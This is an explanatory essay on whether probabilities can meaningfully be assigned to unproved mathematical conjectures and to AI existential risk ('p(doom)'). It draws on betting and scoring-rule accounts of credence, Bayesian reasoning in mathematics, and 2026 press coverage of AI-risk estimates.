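# Can probabilities be assigned to mathematical conjectures and to AI existential risk?

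## The question and the two cases

Most familiar probabilities come from counting. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a gambler reasons from the six faces of a die. But people also assign probabilities to statements that offer nothing obvious to count, and they disagree about whether these numbers mean anything. In the two cases considered here, a number theorist says, "I am 95% sure that the Langlands conjectures are true," and an AI researcher says, "There is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity."

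A critic could call either number meaningless, but for different reasons. The Langlands conjectures are unproved statements of pure mathematics. Each is already true or false, so it is hard to see what the 95% measures. Whether humanity will be destroyed is not yet settled, but the researcher has no past cases to calculate the 10% from, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if it happened.

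The sentence about Langlands is invented, because mathematicians seldom talk this way. Gowers (2023) writes in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that they say "probably" or "almost certainly" and do not assign precise figures, though if pressed they might name odds at which they would bet. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger does advocate precise figures. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) quotes his prediction that a paper from around 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true "with probability larger than 0.99999". Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes.

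### Credence, frequency and chance

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Many writers call it a subjective probability. It differs from two other things that are also called probability.

A frequency is the share of cases in some set that turn out a certain way. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. A physical chance is a feature of a system that doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. For example, an atom of a radioactive element has a one-half chance of decaying within the element's half-life.

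Gowers uses a covered coin to show how credence differs from chance. Someone tosses a coin and hides it under a hand. The outcome is no longer a matter of chance, but an onlooker can still sensibly give heads a probability of 1/2, even if the person who tossed the coin has peeked. The two people then have different credences about the same coin, and neither has made a mistake.

So the fact that a conjecture is already true or false does not rule out a credence in it. But a credence about the coin can be based on a frequency, since tossed coins land heads about half the time. The same is true of some mathematical statements. Gowers took five digits from the middle of a very large power of 2, added them to 1,000,000, and asked whether the result was prime. About 7% of the numbers in that region are prime, so 7% was a reasonable credence until he did the calculation. (The number was 1,006,441,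 which is prime.) Goldbach's conjecture does not obviously belong to a set of similar statements of which a known share are true, and neither does the claim that humanity will go extinct.

### The rules that credences must obey

Probabilities obey three axioms. No probability is less than 0. A statement that must be true has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1, and a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. For example, a person who gives 10% to AI killing everyone within ten years must give at least 10% to AI killing everyone within fifty.

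A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms. This is a weak demand because, as *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) explains, the usual theory requires subjective probabilities to be consistent with one another but not accurate. Two coherent people may therefore give the same conjecture probabilities of 95% and 5%. Philosophers have tried to say more about what a credence is by tying it to bets and to penalties for inaccuracy.

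The probability axioms are also, in one respect, too strong for mathematics. Read strictly, they require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has yet proved, because the theorems must be true if the axioms of arithmetic are. If Goldbach's conjecture is a theorem, such a person must give it a credence of exactly 1, and even 0.99999 would violate the probability axioms.

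Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when evidence arrives. For a statement A and evidence B it reads:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in conjecture A. She notices that A implies a surprising consequence, B, which she thinks would have a probability of only 0.2 if A were false. Her credence then divides into 0.5 for "A and B", 0.1 for "B without A" and 0.4 for "neither". When she proves B, the 0.4 drops out, and A's share of the remaining 0.6 is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If B had a probability of 0.9 even with A false, the same proof would have raised her credence in A only to about 0.53. Gowers finds both patterns in the work of George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote about how mathematicians guess. Gowers also points out that the formula cannot explain where the 0.5 came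 from, because it has probabilities on both sides of the equals sign.

Expected value connects credences with choices. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a flood would cost a town £100 million and the town's credence in a flood this year is 2%, the expected loss is £2 million. A barrier that halves the risk saves an expected £1 million a year and is worth building if it costs less than that. If the initial credence were 0.02%, the same barrier would save an expected £10,000 a year. Because the expected saving is proportional to the credence, people who act on expected value care a lot about where the credence comes from.

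The stake can be years of work rather than money. A mathematician who wants to prove B, and sees that A would imply it, has to decide whether A is likely enough to be worth trying to prove. Gowers and Simon DeDeo, in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), both treat such judgements as a core part of doing mathematics rather than as casual talk about famous problems.

### The Langlands conjectures

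In 1967 the Canadian mathematician Robert Langlands wrote to his colleague André Weil about a link between two distant subjects: number theory, which studies whole numbers and equations, and harmonic analysis, which breaks signals such as sound waves into simple oscillations. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math’s Mysterious Langlands Program Really About?* (2026) works through a small case. It looks for whole-number solutions to x³ = 2 on a clock, where counting returns to zero after a fixed prime number of steps. A clock with 31 steps has three solutions (4, 7 and 20), and a clock with 13 steps has none. Each prime is then assigned 2 if it gives three solutions, 0 if it gives one, and −1 if it gives none. The same list of numbers appears in a highly symmetrical function from harmonic analysis that seems unrelated to the equation. Langlands conjectured that similar matches exist for an enormous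 range of equations and functions.

Mathematicians have proved parts of the Langlands conjectures. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved enough of a related correspondence to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, and in 2024 a group proved a major case of the geometric version in more than 800 pages. Langlands has described the solution his ideas offer to an older problem, the Artin conjecture, as largely conjectural "but no longer entirely". The family of conjectures also keeps growing and changing, and Scientific American's *The Evolving Quest for a Grand Unified Theory of Mathematics* calls it an "ever expanding web". Experts whom Quanta Magazine interviewed described the program in ways that sounded nothing alike. So when a number theorist says she is 95% sure of "the Langlands conjectures", it is unclear which statements she means.

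### AI existential risk and p(doom)

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's credence that this will happen. L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. For years the term was almost an in-joke among people who worried about AI. Cosmos Institute dates its wider fame to 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of developing AI.

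It reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote in a series of posts that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views, and that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

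Coxon's warning, as the press quoted it, contained no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), gave one in a public reply. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the reply, in which he agreed with Coxon and put the risk that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view, not a company estimate.

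News reports changed the figure, its deadline or its source. The Irish Times attributed it to the "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to 2030, apparently merging Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade". L’Express also attributed it to Coxon. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reversed the inequality, reporting a chance of under 10%. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces a post by Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks about a different event, extinction "or similarly bad" outcomes.

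Within two weeks, the columnist Tim Harford called p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in the Financial Times. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview while conceding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### Three complaints

Critics often raise three objections to these numbers together. The first is that the number is meaningless because it describes nothing that could be true or false. The second is that no data, model or agreed method supports 10% over 2% or 40%. The third is that the number does not help with decisions. A Cosmos Institute essay makes all three objections, arguing that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world gives us no information about it, that there is no set of similar events from which to calculate a ratio, and that a figure that ranges from 0 to 99% depending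 on the speaker is about as useful as no figure.

A person can object to the procedure behind a probability without objecting to assigning one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, grants that putting probabilities on uncertain beliefs can help people compare and update them. He objects that Hubinger's number has no data or model behind it, while a journalist who hears "10%" from an alignment lead will assume that it does. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* also allows assigning a probability to AI killing everyone, but argues that it differs structurally from the probability that a bridge fails. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants analysts to have other tools too.

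A number can also be open to criticism only because it isn't useful. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast world demand for computing power, measured in instructions per second. Their number had a clear meaning and a method behind it, and it may even have been accurate, but it did not help because the company needed to know whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles.

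One can also accept only the complaint about meaning, though this is less natural. Suppose mathematicians agreed on a statistical model of the primes and a way to use it to score any conjecture about them. Someone could deny that the score is a probability, since the conjecture is simply true or false, and still accept it as an index, admitting that everyone computes the same score and that researchers who follow it waste fewer years.

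Moving from one complaint to another takes an extra premise, and much of the dispute is about those premises. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these forecasts because there is no method for producing them. They assume that a state owes people reasons for the burdens it imposes on them, and that a guess is not a reason. This principle does not cover private choices, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies. Cosmos Institute argues that the forecasts tell us nothing about the world because nobody can test them, which assumes that a claim is informative only if events could correct it. A reader who rejects either premise can accept the complaint that the argument starts from without accepting its conclusion.

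### How the cases differ

Goldbach's conjecture leaves nothing to interpret. Hubinger's claim is somewhat less exact, because it specifies an event and a period but not what counts as AI doing the killing. If AI systems helped to start a nuclear war, two careful readers could disagree about whether AI had done the killing. "Doom" is even less precise. The Langlands conjectures fall in between, because each one is as exact as Goldbach's once written out, but the label covers a changing collection.

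The kind of ignorance differs too. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) lists Goldbach's conjecture alongside the hypothesis that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes. Both have a definite answer that nobody knows. Cleopatra could have eaten one more grape, though, and the evidence of how many she ate is gone. Goldbach's conjecture could not have turned out otherwise, and mathematicians don't know the answer because they haven't done the reasoning or computation, not because evidence has been lost. The same list includes a version restricted to even numbers up to a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). A computer could in principle decide that version by checking every case, but no real machine could finish.

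With AI, reasoning from current knowledge may not be enough, because the outcome depends on future events, including decisions by governments and companies. They will make some of those decisions in response to forecasts. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the future is produced rather than predicted.

The two cases also differ in how they can be settled. A proof or a counterexample would settle Goldbach's conjecture for everyone, although for some conjectures neither may exist. For AI, forecasters would usually define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. If people are alive in late 2036, they can record that Hubinger's event did not occur, but someone who gave it 10% already thought that was the most likely outcome. If it does occur, there will be no record. A mathematician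 who is often 95% sure can eventually check which of those conjectures were proved and which were refuted, but any surviving list of extinction forecasts will include only forecasts of events that did not happen.

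## What a credence could mean

A credence may describe the person who holds it, even if nobody will ever check it. The founders of the subjective theory of probability thought that it describes how that person would act. If they were right, there must be some situation in which a person would act differently with a credence of 10% than with one of 12%.

### Credence as a fair price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied credences to bets. *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) gives the usual definition. The bet is a ticket that pays a fixed prize if a statement is true. The ticket's price is fair for a person if she would be willing to buy at that price and equally willing to sell. Her betting rate is the fair price divided by the prize, and on this account it is her credence in the statement. A number theorist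 has a credence of 0.95 in Goldbach's conjecture if her fair price is 95p for a ticket on it that pays £1.

According to Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, de Finetti started from the ordinary feeling of being unsure and wanted to express its strength as a number, so that people could work out its consequences mathematically. He denied that physical chances exist, and he thought frequencies could help a person form a judgement but did not define probability. Since he thought that even a coin toss involves no physical chance, he would not have been troubled by the objection that a mathematical conjecture involves none.

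Bets also supply an argument for coherence. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture and 0.5 in its negation. She would consider 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the conjecture is true, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets £1 back and loses 20p whether or not the conjecture is true. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 90p and collect £1, so she would lose 10p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

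Elliot separates a theorem from an argument here. The theorem is that a person's betting prices are safe from Dutch books if, and only if, they obey the probability axioms. The argument adds that credences are betting prices, and concludes that credences must obey the axioms too. Nobody disputes the theorem, so critics go after the added premise. (Since the axioms require a credence of 1 in anything provable, a person who sells a ticket on a provable conjecture for 95p is certain to lose.)

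The price a person names for a bet can differ from her credence for many reasons. She may dislike gambling, or need the money. She may suspect that a stranger who wants to bet against Goldbach's conjecture has found a counterexample. Elliot, who thinks the betting definition is often wrong, discusses people who can anticipate which side of the bet they will be on. Someone who expects to be the seller has a reason to name a price above her credence.

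### Bets that never settle and bets that nobody can collect

Even if the parties agree on which statements "the Langlands conjectures" covers, mathematicians may never prove or refute them, and then no ticket pays. Adding a deadline makes the ticket partly a bet on how good mathematicians are. A person who is 95% sure that the conjectures are true might pay only 10p for a ticket that returns £1 if someone proves them by 2100.

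The parties could agree to return the money if the question is still open in 2100, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a mathematician is 95% sure of Goldbach's conjecture. She thinks a proof has a 10% chance of appearing by 2100 if the conjecture is true. A single counterexample would refute it, so she gives a refutation a 50% chance of appearing by then if the conjecture is false. Her probability for a proof by 2100 is then 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and for a refutation 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The bet stands only in those cases, so her fair price is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.025), or about 79p, even though she is 95% sure of the conjecture. The price measures her credence that the conjecture is true given that it is settled by 2100.

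Extinction is a harder case for defining credences as betting rates. A ticket that pays £1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to the buyer, who will be dead when it pays, and the seller can sell it for a penny knowing they will never have to pay out. Cosmos Institute puts Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) at roughly 95 to 100%, but he would have no more reason to buy the ticket than someone who finds the idea of AI extinction absurd. If a credence were simply a betting rate, everyone's credence in extinction would be 0.

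The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). The world does not count as ended while biological humans are still "running around" on its surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that obeys them.

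It is hard to infer a credence from these terms. Assume that a dollar is worth the same to Yudkowsky whether or not the world is about to end. If money earned no interest, he would break even with a credence of 0.5, because his expected repayment would be $100. But at a real interest rate of 2%, the original $100 grows to about $129 over 13 years, and the break-even credence falls to about 0.35. At 5.5% it falls to roughly 0. Caplan describes the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody will be repaying a mortgage after the end of the world either. This is a good objection, because a pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 2% should have done so instead, however sure of doom he was.

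Yudkowsky replied that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He was joking, but a bet can affect the event it is about. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that a person's credence in a statement can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. If the head of an AI company stakes her fortune on keeping its models under control, she has a new reason to be careful, so the odds she accepts reflect how likely she thinks she is to succeed once she has made the bet. No bet could make Goldbach's conjecture true, although a large enough prize might speed up a proof.

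*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a second taker, Greg Colburn, who accepted $250 up front and must repay $500 if the world survives to the same deadline. Less than four years remained, so he is in effect borrowing at a real rate of more than 18% a year, which is hard to explain as an ordinary loan. Unless he also values the publicity, with interest at 2% he breaks even only if his credence in doom by 2030 is about 0.46. The shorter bet is therefore a better measurement of his credence, though it still shows only which side of a threshold he is on.

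Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks pessimists would if they took their view seriously. That would be a fair challenge to someone whose credence is 95%.

This argument is weak against Hubinger's figure. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, which would justify paying roughly one percentage point more interest on a loan. People differ by more than that in how much interest they are willing to pay.

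Another way to make an AI bet collectable is to bet on something other than extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if he judges that AI's effects on the world economy have passed certain thresholds by the end of 2044. People will probably be around to settle that bet, but its odds are only about economic upheaval.

### Penalties for inaccuracy

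A scoring rule is a formula that penalises a stated probability according to what then happened. It serves much the same purpose as a bet but doesn't need an opponent. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false.

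Suppose a person's credence is p and she states the number q. Her expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest, at 0, when q = p. So she does best by stating her real credence. If it is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.9 and 0.30 for saying 1. Other formulas can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the gap between q and the outcome, not the square of that gap, her expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, and she would do best to say 1.

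The Brier score also penalises incoherence. The mathematician with credences of 0.7 in a conjecture and 0.5 in its negation gets a total penalty of 0.34 if the conjecture is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given her a lower penalty in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. This argument for coherence does not depend on betting.

This describes how a person could reveal a credence she already has, if she cares about the penalty. It doesn't define credence independently, since calculating the expected penalty requires her credence p. She has little reason to care about a penalty for the case of extinction, because she wouldn't be alive to receive it. If she can be penalized only when humanity survives, her expected penalty for stating q is (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is 0, so she should say 0 even if her credence is 0.9.

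The score can still measure how far a credence is from the truth, even if no one is around to calculate it. A credence of 0.95 in Goldbach's conjecture already has a penalty of 0.0025 if the conjecture is true or 0.9025 if it is false, though mathematicians don't yet know which.

### Credences read off choices

The American statistician Leonard Savage derived credences from preferences. He showed that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain conditions, she acts as if she assigned probabilities to events and values to outcomes, and always preferred the action with the highest expected value. The conditions fix the probabilities uniquely, so an observer who knew all her preferences could work out her credences without asking her for a number.

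The conditions are demanding. She must be able to rank any two actions, and her rankings must not be circular. When two actions have the same result in some circumstances, she must ignore those circumstances in choosing between them. An outcome must also be worth the same to her whatever else is true. Extinction clearly violates this last condition, because £100 is worth nothing to someone who is dead. Without that condition, choices may reveal only a probability multiplied by a value. One official might give extinction a credence of 10%, while another gives it 1% but considers it ten times as bad. They would pay the same amount to halve the risk, so nobody could tell from that decision which official held which credence.

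Savage's approach also needs a complete list of the ways the world might be. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* imagines someone at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in the deck, or even what a card game is. She could assign probabilities based on her confused picture of the game, but asking some questions first would be more sensible. Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, so the list is easy to write, although one of the two entries is impossible and we don't know which. "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not" are also a complete list. But a government choosing between policies needs to know the routes to each outcome, and like the poker player, it may not know enough to list them.

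Comparing a statement with a lottery of known odds avoids several of these problems. A number theorist could be asked to choose between winning a prize if a conjecture is true and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is white. If she prefers the conjecture when 94 balls are white and the urn when 96 are, her credence in the conjecture is about 0.95. How much she values the prize doesn't matter, because both options offer the same one. But she has to imagine that someone who knows whether the conjecture is true will award the prize.

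For extinction, the comparison can use dangers instead of prizes. Imagine a machine that will draw one ball at random from an urn of 100 and kill everyone if the ball is black. A researcher can remove either the machine or the risk from AI, but not both. If she would remove the AI risk when there are 9 black balls and the machine when there are 11, her credence in extinction from AI is about 0.10. Both dangers have the same outcome, so how bad she thinks it is doesn't affect her choice, and nobody needs to collect a prize. If she has no settled preference anywhere between 5 and 20 black balls, a range would describe her credence better than 0.10 does.

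### Credence as a basic concept

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that the leading attempts to define degree of belief in terms of behaviour, including de Finetti's bets and accounts based on preferences, all fail. They propose instead treating it as a basic concept that a theory of rational belief and decision does not need to define.

On this view, a bet is evidence of a credence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. No one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, which makes a credence about extinction hard to measure but doesn't show that no such credence exists. The same is true of a conjecture that mathematicians never settle.

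This seems to me the most natural reading

 of what the number theorist and the AI researcher mean, but it gives up something that de Finetti wanted. He insisted on concepts that people could verify. If a researcher would make all the same choices with a credence of 0.10 as with 0.12, Eriksson and Hájek's view allows for a difference between the two but does not explain what it consists in. Elliot observes that philosophers elsewhere have largely abandoned the demand that a concept come with a way to measure it, though people who work on probability still discuss it.

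### A more exact word for "unlikely"

The blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* offers a defence that needs less theory. Alexander imagines a team of experts studying whether humans can land on Mars by 2050. They find serious flaws in every planned rocket, and their leader reports that a landing is "very unlikely". Nobody would call her report meaningless. But humans are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, and these are plainly different degrees of unlikelihood. She could invent more phrases and hope that everyone understands them the same way, or she could say "5%". A space agency might act differently on 5% than on 25%, but "unlikely" covers both.

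Alexander treats a statement of someone's p(doom) as the same type of claim as "climatologists believe that global warming is real". Both give the conclusion of people with relevant knowledge, and anyone who wants the reasons has to look them up. This answers the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning.

The defence applies equally to mathematics. If "Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true" means something, it is hard to see how replacing "almost certainly" with "99%" could make it meaningless. But the number could be more precise than the speaker's opinion. A person can be sure that one hill is higher than another without having any opinion about their heights in metres. Alexander replies that the extra digits in good forecasters' numbers carry real information, but this applies to people who have a track record on questions that get resolved.

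In an internet forum argument about the same issue, one participant claimed that attaching a number to a common-sense belief is meaningless. Another answered that a probability gets its meaning from its connections with other numbers. He argued that giving the Democrats a 40% chance of keeping the House of Representatives and the Republicans a 70% chance of winning it would be a mistake, and that meaningless numbers could not be mistaken. The critic was unconvinced and imagined guessing, without any observations, that an asteroid weighs 4.5237 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That guess conflicts with the claim that the asteroid is a sphere of radius one kilometre with the density of water, but the conflict does not connect the guess with the actual asteroid.

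The critic's asteroid example supports a different conclusion from the one he drew. The guess is meaningful, and may well be false, but nothing justifies its digits. He made a better point about ordinary decisions, which was that when he jumps over a ditch, he simply feels that it is safe and could not turn the feeling into a number. Another participant replied that varying the stakes would reveal one. Suppose avoiding a longer walk is worth 1 unit to him, a sprained ankle is as bad as losing 20 units, and death is as bad as losing a million. If he jumps when a fall would only sprain his ankle but refuses when it would kill him, his credence in falling is between about 1 in a million and 1 in 21. These choices give his feeling some numerical content, but the range is enormous, and he may have no further dispositions that would narrow it.

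### The coin and the unknown

A single number also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives three examples: a fair coin, a coin that someone suspects is biased but doesn't know which way, and an unfamiliar process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in each case. Alexander accepts this because he thinks a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence. He compares it to answering "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second question, but "no" is a fine answer to both.

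The difference in knowledge does show up in a person's other credences. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is 50%, as it is for a fair coin. After one head, the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 90%, and the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. For a coin known to be fair, the probability of another head stays at 50%. So a coherent person's credences can represent the difference, but saying "50%" doesn't communicate it. Someone who hears "10%" from an AI researcher likewise can't tell whether next month's evidence might move that estimate to 11% or to 60%.

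Alexander goes further and says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. *A limitation of usual Bayesian reasoning*, a forum post, disputes a similar rule for nonsense questions such as "are bloxors greeblic?" One difficulty is that the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one division to another. If the options are that AI destroys the world and that it doesn't, an even split gives destruction a probability of 1/2. If the first option is divided into AI destroying the world by accident and someone using AI to destroy it on purpose, an even split among the three options gives destruction 2/3.

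This matters less for AI than it might seem, because nobody is totally ignorant about it. Alexander starts with a low figure because most technologies have not destroyed the world, then raises it because AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He arrives at 20% for this century. Each step goes in a reasonable direction, but nothing in the argument determines how large it should be.

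### Meaning and merit

A well-defined conjecture and a well-defined extinction event can both have meaningful credences, but defining credence through bets and penalties requires a different adjustment for each. For the conjecture, it is enough to imagine someone announcing the answer. For extinction, an announcement would come too late to pay anyone, so the credence has to be revealed beforehand, by a prepaid bet or a choice between dangers. Those who follow Eriksson and Hájek need neither adjustment.

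None of this makes 10% a better estimate than 40%. Alexander tries to show that such numbers can also be worth using, with the example of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader would do better over many such questions with their numbers than with random ones. Alexander says anyone who refuses to call the 17% a probability can call it a "shmrobability", but should still treat it exactly the same way. He then gives his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans. But the trader has reason to use Samotsvety's number because of the group's record, and that reason doesn't apply to the question of extinction.

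Cosmos Institute replies in its essay that such a number is either a rough heuristic, which nobody should put into an expected-value calculation, or a serious input to policy, which should meet the standards for one. This is an objection to how people use the number, and even a rough number can have a meaning. Cosmos Institute also claims that a credence cannot be wrong about the world. The Brier score gives a reason to doubt this. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a credence of 0.95 is closer to the truth than one of 0.05, and it was closer before anyone knew. But a mathematician can't use the score to choose between the two today, so she needs evidence about the conjecture itself.

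## How mathematicians reach confidence in unproved statements

Mathematicians are much surer of some unproved statements than of others. Gowers reports extreme confidence in Goldbach's conjecture and near certainty that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Opinion on the Riemann hypothesis is more cautious. Gowers, speaking "very much as a non-expert", would give it a probability of at least 90%. None of the three has been proved, so the differences in confidence must come from other evidence.

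### Evidence short of proof

Many kinds of evidence support the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, whose inputs are points in a plane, equals zero only on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays about as close to the standard estimate as it would if the primes were distributed at random.

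The simplest evidence for the Riemann hypothesis comes from checking cases. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, reports that the number of zeros checked grew from 15 in 1903 to 10 trillion in 2004, all of them on the critical line. Mathematicians have also proved some consequences of the hypothesis without assuming it. One is the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, according to which about one in every ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). Franklin considers this only moderate support, because the hypothesis is much stronger than the theorem.

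Mathematicians have also proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. Gowers heard a colleague, Aled Walker, call this the most convincing evidence of all. The zeta function arises so naturally that one would expect its zeros either to all lie on the line or to scatter around it, and it is hard to think of a natural set of points that would lie only partly on the line. André Weil's proof of the corresponding statement for certain other zeta functions also supports the Riemann hypothesis by analogy, though Franklin notes that not all experts find the analogy close.

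Finally, people have tried to refute these statements and failed. Andrew Odlyzko computed 175 million consecutive zeros of the Riemann zeta function at a height of about 10²⁰, where theory suggested an exception to the Riemann hypothesis was more likely, and found none. He remained agnostic, because the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even those zeros may not be typical. For P and NP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points to thousands of problems as hard as anything in NP and thousands of others that have fast algorithms. A single problem in both groups would prove that P equals NP, and nobody has found one.

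### Pólya's rules

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya gave rules for how such evidence should affect belief. If a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. The increase is large if B was improbable in itself and small if B was likely anyway. If A is only analogous to B, the truth of B makes A somewhat more credible.

The rules about consequences follow from Bayes' rule. When A implies B, the probability of B given A is 1, and the formula reduces to:

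P(A given B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

If a conjecture A implies B, confirming B divides the credence in A by P(B). Since P(B) is never more than 1, this can't lower the credence, and it raises it most when B seemed improbable.

The rule about analogy needs an extra step. Pólya suggested that A and B might both follow from some more general statement. If B is true, the general statement becomes more credible, and so does A. The philosopher David Corfield discusses an example on the mathematics wiki nLab. The Poincaré conjecture says that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston proposed a broader claim, the geometrization conjecture, which implies it. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture,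 but experts came to believe both. (Grigori Perelman later proved them.)

Morgan called this paradoxical. Corfield disagrees, and the probability axioms support him. They imply that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If a topologist's credence in geometrization rises to 0.9, their credence in the Poincaré conjecture, which follows from geometrization, must therefore rise from 0.5 to at least 0.9.

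Corfield also uses Bayes' rule to explain how an already known fact can still be evidence. A student with shaky calculus works out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and she is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is zero, her formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but she hadn't known that her formula agreed with it. Corfield supposes that she had given a 10% chance to the formula being both wrong and able to pass this test, so her credence rises to about 83%. Much mathematical evidence consists of noticing logical consequences in this way, which someone who already believed every logical consequence of her beliefs could not do.

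Corfield finds Bayes' rule useful, but he doubts that it helps much with the questions he considers central, such as why mathematicians keep looking for better concepts of space and symmetry. Franklin goes further and holds that logic fixes the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conjecture. If two mathematicians have the same evidence for a conjecture, and one has a credence of 95% and the other 5%, both may be coherent, but on Franklin's view at most one can be right.

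However, Franklin doesn't claim that anyone can calculate the degree of support. He thinks an exact number is natural when the only relevant evidence is a proportion, for example that a drug cures 89% of patients. For most conjectures he gives only verbal judgements such as "almost certain".

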